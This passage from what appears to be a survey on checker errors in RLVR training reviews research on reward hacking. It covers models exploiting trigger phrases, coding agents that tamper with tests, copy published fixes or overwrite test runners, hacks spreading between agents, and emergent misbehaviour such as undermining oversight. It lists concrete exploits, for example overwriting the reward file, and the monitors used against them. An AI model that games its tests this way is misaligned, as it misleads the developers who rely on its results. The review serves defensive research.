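The backward correction subtracts one constant from every label and divides the result by another. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which cancels the subtraction, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the division. The advantages are therefore the same as they would be without the correction, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalisation.

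El Mansouri and colleagues correct the labels first but replace the divisor. Their method has four steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the training questions. Keep half of the reference answers and corrupt the rest, for example by changing numbers, then count how often the checker gets each kind wrong.
2. Apply the backward correction to the labels in each group.
3. Subtract the group mean.
4. Divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker would give, which they get by subtracting the variance due to label errors from the variance of the corrected labels.

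In a group of eight rollouts with only one marked 1, correcting for the running example's error rates raises that rollout's advantage from about +2.5 to +3.2. At a 2% success rate, nearly three quarters of rollouts marked 1 are failures, and the correction raises their advantages too. It restores the average size of the update but adds noise. For Dr. GRPO, the last step is omitted.

With a real reward model, the correction helped most on GSM8K, where it raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B trained with Dr. GRPO from 52.5% to 59.2%. The reward model there was AceMath-7B-RM, whose errors are mostly false negatives. On programming problems, where the reward model had 53% false positives and 23% false negatives, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. With artificial errors at J = 0.7, the correction recovered less than half of the points Qwen3-4B had lost, raising its score from 39.5% to 45.2%.

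These gains may not require a correction. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions, so under Dr. GRPO the correction divides every advantage by J, which has the same effect as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. At J = 0.5, Llama-3.2-1B reached 68.5% with the correction and 53.0% without it. With perfect labels and no correction, it reached only 65.7%, so a weaker penalty might have helped even without label errors. Weakening the penalty is also a simpler change to try first.

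The GRPO results also show how much individual runs vary. According to the paper's own analysis, correcting the labels but keeping the ordinary division should have no effect, but scores changed by −3.7, +0.8 and −0.3 points in three comparisons. If the software normalised as described, those changes are due to chance, and several of the reported gains are no larger.

The estimated rates can also be wrong for the policy being trained. A reference answer with altered numbers may be easier to reject than a plausible mistake by the policy, which would make the measured false-positive rate too low. Measuring the rates on the policy's own rollouts avoids this problem but requires trusted labels.

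Corrections based on average error rates cannot repair errors that follow a pattern. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect answer keys, and accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with clean ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that these keys came from the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. The forward correction failed there even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answer keys worked.

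### Should a designer favour precision or J?

Plesner and colleagues advise designers to favour precision, even if the checker then rejects more correct work. Rad and colleagues advise measuring J, which weights both error rates equally.

The case for precision comes from an experiment in which language models acted as judges, predicting whether code would pass each test. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 70.4%, and the one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 87.1%. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's precision was about 15 points lower. However, the researchers did only one run per judge and measured each judge on rollouts from the policy it had trained. A judge's precision falls when the policy succeeds less often, so the poor training result may have caused part of the gap in precision. The researchers acknowledge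 in an appendix that the experiment doesn't show false positives to be more harmful than false negatives.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but this test could not settle the question either. Each error applied to a whole group of rollouts, so every rollout in a group got full reward if only false positives occurred and no reward if only false negatives did. In both cases, the rewards did not show which rollouts were correct, so swapping the two rates did not change what the policy could learn.

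The formula for GRPO's relative speed shows why both pieces of advice are partly right. It can be rewritten as:

relative speed = √(J × (precision − share of true successes among rollouts marked 0))

Precision and J both matter, and which matters more depends on how often the policy succeeds. The table compares the checker from the running example with a stricter one that has 0.5% false positives and 30% false negatives.

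| | Running example | Stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Precision at 2% success | 27% | 74% |
| Relative speed at 2% success | 48% | 71% |
| Precision at 50% success | 95% | 99% |
| Relative speed at 50% success | 85% | 73% |

The stricter checker has higher precision but a lower J than the more lenient one. It is better for hard tasks, but the lenient checker is better once the policy succeeds half the time.

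This may also explain why two experiments disagree about which error is worse. At the same J, false positives slow learning more when the success rate is below 50%, and false negatives slow it more when the rate is above 50%. Rad and colleagues' models never exceeded a 21% success rate, and false positives did more harm. On GSM8K, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster. That fits if the models' success rates were above 50% for most of training. This is plausible for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but less so for the smaller one, since the half-billion-parameter model in Mroueh's experiment reached only 37.5%.

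For random errors, the correlation between the label and true success is therefore a better guide than precision or J alone, as long as the designer measures it at the policy's current success rate. By this measure, it may help to start training with a strict checker and accept more borderline work as the policy improves. But a lenient checker is riskier if its false positives aren't random, because even a policy that succeeds more often can learn to trigger them.

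## Handling errors the policy can learn to exploit

Two checkers with the same error rate can push a policy in opposite directions. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts meet the goal, and 8 of the 80 failures special-case the test. One checker accepts each failure with 10% probability. The other accepts only the 8 failures that special-case the test. Both have a false-positive rate of 10% and pass 28 rollouts on average.

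With the first checker, rollouts that special-case get an average label of 0.10, and the others average 0.30, so training makes special-casing rarer. With the second, rollouts that special-case always get a label of 1, and the others average 20/92, or about 0.22, so training makes special-casing more common.

A trigger is a feature of an answer that produces a false positive. Let f be the share of rollouts that contain the trigger, t their average label and s the average label of the rest. In a model where the policy chooses only between using the trigger and not using it, and the update doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

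rate of change of f = learning rate × (t − s) × [f(1 − f)]²

Training therefore amplifies a trigger only if the trigger earns more reward than the alternatives (t greater than s). The policy must also reach the trigger often enough, because halving a small f cuts the speed of amplification to about a quarter. As the policy gets better at the real task, s rises, so a trigger that spreads slowly can lose most of its advantage before it becomes common.

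Some errors repeat without meeting these conditions. A weak test may accept the same wrong program every time, but that program gets no more reward than a correct one and passes on only one task.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the exact answer, so the researchers could add known errors to the labels and still measure true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new questions after 500 updates. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

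| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
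| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The first three errors mostly delayed learning, and the next two led to a plateau. When near misses counted as correct, almost every rollout earned a 1 by about step 50, so rollouts in the same group got equal marks and training stalled. The plateau scores reflect less learning than they seem to, because the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly.

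The last error caused a collapse. The policy began writing code and inventing the code's output, rather than just adding the word "python" to its usual working. In the "Certainly" case, the policy put the word in front of working that was still mostly correct.

To capture this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. They then trained OLMo3-7B once on each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

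| Accepted phrase | Share of rollouts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases correlated with correct work led to plateaus, while those correlated with wrong work led to collapse if they were common at the start but did little harm if they were rare. By the formula above, a phrase in 12.8% of rollouts spreads about four times as fast as one in 5.9%, which may be why "reason step by" took over and "let me verify" did not.

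A checker with a lower error rate can still train a less accurate policy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. A one-sided error probably teaches the policy to guess consistently high or low.

Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but a designer would probably not want either behavior.

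An exploit's success rate matters as well as its frequency. When the "python" error worked only half the time, neither model exploited it. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse. This fits the condition that t must exceed s, because an honest policy can eventually succeed more than half the time. It also suggests drawing hidden tests at random for each rollout, so that a trick that passes only some of them is rewarded less often.

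A checker that ruins one policy can be harmless for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted near misses, the model's accuracy fell at every tolerance tested except the tightest, probably because it could already produce near misses easily. The main results held across three random seeds, two other update rules and a 32-billion-parameter model, but all of them come from short arithmetic problems with checker errors that the researchers designed.

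### Mixing trusted labels into the reward

If a designer can't repair the checker, they can replace its labels with trusted ones on some updates. Egashira and colleagues did this with their exact checker. Using it on every tenth update turned most plateaus into delays, but only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Preventing that collapse required the exact checker on every second update.

The policy usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything and gave no training signal, so nearly all the useful learning came from the updates with trusted labels. This works for a habit like saying "Certainly", which is compatible with correct arithmetic. But inventing the output of code is incompatible with doing the work correctly, so updates from the two checkers push the policy in opposite directions.

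Each update used 256 rollouts, so using trusted labels on every tenth update would require 12,800 judgments over the whole run, and using them on every second update would require 64,000. A slow program or an expensive model may be able to supply that many, but human reviewers rarely could. Real trusted labels also contain errors, which the policy can learn to exploit once the labels are part of the reward. The designer therefore needs a separate set of trusted labels to measure the result.

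### Changing the check so the shortcut fails

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut that models found without any planted error. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and lists which trains go east. The model has to write a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and the checker applies the rule and compares the result with the list. A model can pass without finding any rule by copying the list, for example by writing that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west.

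GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did this on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 74% of the hardest quarter. GPT-5 mini did it on none of the puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Models that Helff and colleagues believed had not been trained with RLVR never did it. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that RLVR was the cause.

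Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in the checker. The second checker renamed the trains before applying the rule. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a copied list fails because it refers to the old names. With the ordinary checker, the reward kept climbing after about step 250 while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

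This check needs no new answer key and doesn't reject correct rules. Designers can use the same idea wherever a change to the task should not affect a correct solution. For the SymPy bug, they could run each patch on a point with different coordinates, which would catch a special case for the point (1, 2). It would not catch CodeStory's patch, which fails only on imaginary coordinates. Renaming likewise catches only solutions that depend on names.

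Policies can exploit model judges too, and some have learned to get a reward of 1 by giving empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a defence that searches for false positives and retrains the judge on them. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found inputs that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

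### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when an ordinary test suite, with its errors, is used as the reward. Each Python problem in MBPP has about three tests, and an extended version has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in one arm and the extended tests in the other. Each arm had five runs of 400 updates, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

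The original tests raised training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but accuracy on held-out problems was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on this drop in accuracy was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang set beforehand. Two other small models also stayed within that limit. However, training added only 1.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy, so a drop of 0.75 would be a large share of the gain.

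About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and Zhang's audit found that roughly half of those were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they were run. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong code received all the positive advantage.

Even so, the share of false positives didn't grow during training. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. When a correct program passed in the same group as a wrong one, both received the same reward. Runs of 800 updates on two of the models also showed no growth, although for one of them the test could have missed a moderate increase.

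Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason why these errors didn't spread while others came to dominate. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points under GRPO. When it was the same for all 64, that share rose by 66 points, even though the false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

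The problems affect one another because they share the network's parameters. Accepting an answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the pattern disappeared.

A keyword that works on every sum, or a copied list that works on every puzzle, resembles the shared wrong answer, while a faulty program that passes one MBPP problem resembles the separate ones. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on a language model. If it is right, Zhang's result gives little reassurance about a trick that works across a whole training set. Zhang also used small models and short problems, so his result is weak evidence about agents that work for a hundred turns.

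### What an audit can predict

Before training, Zhang audited the tests by sampling only 16 programs per problem from the untrained model. He measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Problems with a higher share tended to be those where training later rewarded false positives more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models). Repairing the 18 weakest test suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

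Sixteen samples still miss some problems with false positives. Rollouts from training revealed false positives on 74 problems that had looked clean, so the audit is worth repeating on those rollouts. The method also needs a stricter set of tests for comparison, and it can't measure how much the false positives will harm the policy.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict what kind of failure would occur. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that decided it. The correct features could be computed exactly. One faulty checker gave the model credit if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision, even if it also cited unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite about eight features when only three mattered. Its reward reached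 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

Before training, the researchers gave each checker pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. A checker that rewarded only completeness did so 13.2% of the time, and one with random errors did so 14.3% of the time. The completeness checker led the policy to pad its explanations, while random errors only weakened learning. The researchers could tell the two checkers apart by also recording whether each tended to score explanations too high or too low. They couldn't use these measurements to predict the size of the damage, which varied between training setups. The checkers gave graded scores, so the percentages may not apply to pass-or-fail labels.

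Li and colleagues show why an error count isn't enough to choose a repair. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of false positives. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared led to 98.7% true accuracy, compared with 90.9% for removing wrong answers that differed between problems. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. An auditor should therefore group false positives by how they work and first repair the kind that works on the most tasks.

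### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key harms a policy's training more than a weak test does, because it also rejects the correct answer. Suppose the key to a question is a common mistake that accounts for 30% of the policy's wrong answers. On that question, the false-positive rate is 30%, the false-negative rate is 100% and J is −0.3, even if J is high over the whole dataset.

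In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, the answer keys that lowered accuracy had errors the policy could learn to exploit. The average training reward was 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones, and the policy's answers became shorter and less varied. With several attempts per problem, the trained policy solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

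None of the five alternative update rules tested, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the forward correction, reliably helped when half of the answer keys were wrong. The forward correction treats all questions alike, so it can't reverse the update only on those with a wrong key.

Zhu and Kang also explain why some earlier work found wrong answer keys nearly harmless. They rechecked a widely used set of supposedly wrong keys and found that at least 16% were right. Ordinary human errors also hurt training. In a sample of 600 database questions, 62% had faults, and training on corrected versions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

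Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong answer keys that the policy can produce from those it can't. A key that no rollout matches wastes computation but produces no reward. Random whole numbers seem to be more harmful as keys, since Zhu and Kang's model ended up below its starting accuracy with them. A policy can occasionally match such a number by chance, and GRPO gives a lone match a large advantage.

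Yang and colleagues replace a suspect key with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and is becoming more frequent. Average accuracy on mathematics rose by 3.6 points with unreachable wrong keys and 3.9 with reachable ones. Their analysis assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. That may be false for keys taken from the model's most common mistakes, where this method could confirm the error.

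### Responding to warning signs

A rising reward doesn't show which rewarded answers are wrong, and neither do more detailed logs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even a record of every prompt, rollout, label, probability and gradient isn't enough to tell which of the answers the checker accepted are correct. Confirming most of the signs below therefore requires some trusted labels.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
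|---|---|---|
| The starting policy already produces a false positive that works on many tasks | A trigger within easy reach | Repair the checker before training |
| Most groups soon get all 1s, but trusted accuracy is flat | Plateau | Pause and repair, or mix in trusted labels |
| Reward rises while trusted accuracy falls | Collapse | Stop, repair and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| One phrase, format or kind of padding spreads as reward rises | A new trigger | Remove the feature from some answers and see whether their labels change |
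| Training reward is well above the score on stricter tests, but the gap is steady | Weak tests on particular tasks | Repair the weakest suites and rely on held-out results |
| Reward is unusually high, but the policy solves fewer tasks over many attempts | Wrong answer keys | Recheck the keys |

After a collapse, restarting training is safer than continuing it, because removing the cause may not be enough for the agent to recover. It was not enough for Wang's agent with the prediction bonus.

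The evidence for each defence is narrow. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. They found no studies of checkers used to train agents on long tasks.

| Defence | Tested on | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels on some updates | Decimal arithmetic | The trigger persists, and preventing collapse takes many labels |
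| Renaming objects in the task | Logic puzzles, one 7-billion-parameter model | Misses shortcuts that don't depend on names |
| Retraining the judge | One pair of policy and judge | A new search finds more false positives |
| Adding stricter tests | Short Python problems, three small models | Little gain in accuracy |
| Correcting the update | Wrong keys in mathematics and database questions | No reliable gain |
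| Replacing suspect keys with the majority answer | Mathematics problems | May adopt a popular mistake |

Repairing the checker should usually come first, because it removes the reward for the exploit instead of trying to outweigh it. Agents can also earn a false 1 by altering the tests themselves, and none of the defences in this table would stop that.

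## Stopping agents from tampering with the check or looking up the answer

A model that only writes an answer can fool a checker only through that answer. An agent with a command line can also tamper with the tests, or with the software that runs them, so that a wrong patch passes. It can also find the developers' fix, in the project's later history or online, and copy it. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes the training of software agents, treats tampering and copying as separate problems because a copied patch may be correct.

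A label based on the final code gives a copied fix the same reward as an honest repair, so training reinforces both equally. Adding tests doesn't help, because a copied patch can be identical to one the agent worked out itself. The designer has to block access to the existing fix or check how the agent arrived at its patch.

Tampering usually leaves changes in the files, but a checker that runs the tests in the agent's own workspace misses them, because the agent may have changed the tests there.

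### The shortcuts agents take

Qwen Team used an automated review to look for shortcuts in recorded rollouts of Qwen-Turbo, a model it was training to fix bugs. It had already deleted later repository history that could contain the fix and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. On average, 60.0% of rollouts passed the tests. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared and how often rollouts with that behaviour passed.

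| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −0.11 |
| Searches the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | −0.04 |
| Shapes the patch around how grading might work | 8.8% | 56.4% | −0.02 |
| Alters the test set-up, such as which tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% | −0.11 |
| Searches outside sources for information on the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | +0.01 |
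| Retrieves the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% | +0.05 |
| Alters tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | −0.05 |

Only the two behaviours that look for an existing fix elsewhere had a higher pass rate than average. Qwen Team takes this as a sign that cleaning the environment had reduced the benefit of the other behaviours. But agents may turn to shortcuts mainly when a task is hard. Rollouts that tamper with the tests could then pass less often than average but more often than they would have without tampering. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so training depends on how pass rates differ within each task, which the table doesn't show.

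Difficulty appears to prompt shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave released coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. The models had no network access and couldn't change files, and the repositories contained no later commit history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui attributes this to training in environments that leaked answers, but didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks.

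The count also depends on what qualifies as cheating. Gui treats listing a repository's entire history as ordinary engineering, but the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the same command as one of its keywords for counting hacking attempts during training. Gui's most serious category, however, includes listing the machine's installed libraries, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons.

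Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of script-based graders for tool-using agents in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 released frontier models.

### How the behaviour starts and spreads

A model can bring a habit of tampering from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can also pass by editing either the file that states the problem or the file that tests the answer. A separate program checks the arithmetic, which gives an exact measure of true success.

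The researchers first trained eight models on this task with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated GRPO with those six, but first trained them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Every solution had passed the test, but about 1.2%, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. This time, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts, and their true success collapsed. The other four cheated much less, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

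Selecting training examples by the checker's label had let in examples of cheating. When the researchers used the true label to remove them and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%. Designers who use a stronger model's rollouts as training examples should therefore audit them as carefully as the reward. They can do this once, before training starts.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating on its own, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

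The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that special-cased them rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Special-casing differs from disabling a test, so the model seems to have learned something more general than one technique. A model judge identified these cases, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

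A shortcut that fails early in training can also return. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that runs the tests, though the prompt didn't mention this. In roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many rollouts, but their own code failed the replacements too. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they began replacing the tests with code that checks nothing, and soon did so in most rollouts. Both models followed this pattern in all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked the tests in 99.9% of its rollouts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%.

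Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward honest work earned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to overwriting tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. This fits the earlier point that a trigger spreads only if it earns more than the alternatives. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also found that adding easier problems can reduce hacking. A few early steps without hacking are therefore weak evidence that a loophole is harmless, especially on hard tasks.

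Agents can pick up a hack from each other's code without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models until they hacked a test suite, then showed some of their passing solutions to other models working on different problems. The table shows how often four of the other models submitted a confirmed hack after seeing five examples.

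| Model | Examples alter how test results are reported | Examples end the test run early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Models copied the hack in the first column more often, possibly because it sits in a settings file that resembles normal test infrastructure, and some models may have taken it for a project convention. Models could also copy hacks during training wherever rollouts share code or a memory, so designers should screen what the rollouts share. Code review reduced the number of hacks that the agents delivered, but separate reviewing agents sometimes also rejected genuine solutions.

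### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack tests in coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight (described in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the hacking no longer leads to the wider misbehaviour.

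Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and their prompts hinted at ways to get past the tests. Afterwards, they put the models in unrelated situations, such as one where a model could frame a colleague to expand its own role. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

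The later evidence on inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on the models tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the wider misbehaviour so that it appears only in some contexts. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the prompt, but true success dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

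Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated and defended this view when questioned. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misbehaviour measure, worse than models not trained on the documents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a model's character beforehand doesn't prevent the hacking itself either, based on tests of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

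Removing the loopholes from the environment avoids these uncertainties. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes also showed low misbehaviour, and they had to solve the problems to earn the reward.

### Removing the opportunity

The first defence is to isolate the grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that during training, the developers moved each finished patch to a separate environment before testing it. Changes the agent had made to its own machine therefore couldn't directly affect the result.

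Isolation has to cover the code under test as well, because the grader runs that code. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own checkers for Multi-step SWE and found several ways in:

| Attack | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the reward file | Passes | Send the score through a channel the agent can't write to |
| A planted component reports every test as passed | Passes | Make the grader's own test runner load first |
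| A program reads the stored expected outputs | Passes 62 of 133 cases | Run the agent's code under an account that can't read them |
| A wrapper runs a hidden copy of the official program | Passes | Scan every file the agent can write, including compressed ones |

They also give a reward of 0 if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should. Otherwise, an agent could pass by preventing the difficult tests from running.

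In Wu and Tang's experiments, preventing the model from overwriting the tests worked better than any penalty they tried. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of test problems after training without permission to overwrite the tests, compared with 1.2% after training with it. Adding the best penalty while keeping the permission raised the rate to 12.0%. Wu and Tang granted the permission on purpose to study hacking, and they note that restricting it is generally simpler than their own remedy.

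The grader should then rebuild the program from the agent's source code, because a finished program that the agent left behind may not match the source or even be the agent's own work. For speed tests, Zeng and colleagues also have the grader build its own timer and confirm that the library uses the function being timed.

Hiding and varying the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that works only for known cases. Zeng and colleagues change the inputs on every timed call and use separate inputs to check correctness and speed. Some of their tasks rely on official test suites that anyone can read, so the grader also runs altered versions. For software that processes Ethereum transactions, for example, it changes account balances and transaction limits, which changes the correct outputs. It also helps to include cases that an agent will fail if it always gives the most common answer.

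Next, the designer has to remove stored answers and cut off network access. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how agents in training looked for published fixes. One agent was working on a bug in the testing tool pytest, and it installed a newer release and read the source code. Others downloaded repaired files or read the discussion of the original bug.

MiMo's developers deleted later repository history, which could contain the fix. Building the project with the reference patch applied may also leave logs, compiled files or cached copies that reveal the solution, so the developers removed these too. They kept the third-party packages that the agent needed to work offline.

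The developers then had a dedicated agent attack the prepared environments. It found many exploits that they hadn't seen in training and that the cleaning had missed. It found more after each round of repairs, and the developers kept fixing them until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. Since a single attacker could still have missed some, they also kept auditing rollouts during training in case the policy found new exploits.

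A designer can't always switch off the network, because some tasks need it. In Multi-step SWE, 56 of the 69 tasks allow network access only to the model, but the 13 that involve moving old software to newer platforms allow public network access. For these 13, restricting particular sites and reviewing the rollouts matter more.

Hardening doesn't have to make tasks more difficult to solve honestly. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of graders for tool-using agents in which hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing task success.

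### Reviewing rollouts and penalising hacks

Qwen Team's cleaned environment still left agents some ways to find an existing fix, so the team added a monitor that reads the whole rollout. The monitor checks the commands, network requests, files opened and edited, and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for and how to respond. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on its tokens reduces the reward.

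Qwen Team updates the list as the policy changes. At regular intervals, it samples new rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. A reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in these, and recurring ones go on the list for the next round of training.

The table compares training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A patch that passes the tests counts as a hacked pass if it sets off the monitor and a clean pass if it doesn't.

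| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1% on average. A designer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though more than two fifths of its passes were hacked.

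However, the same kind of monitor both guided the training and measured the result, so hacks it missed counted as clean passes and legitimate rollouts it flagged counted as hacks. The behaviour that the monitor recognises changed a lot, but measuring how much hacking remained would require trusted labels from another source.

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents, but this study had appeared four months before their survey. It covers one model family and one type of task, so the evidence is still limited.

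Automatic review is much less reliable for some hacks than for others. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on artificial examples of hacking by coding agents. Showing a model ten rollouts together raised its detection score (F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.45 to 0.63, but scores for hacks that depend on what the code means stayed between 0 and 0.4. Special-casing a test can look like ordinary programming, while downloading a fix leaves an obvious record.

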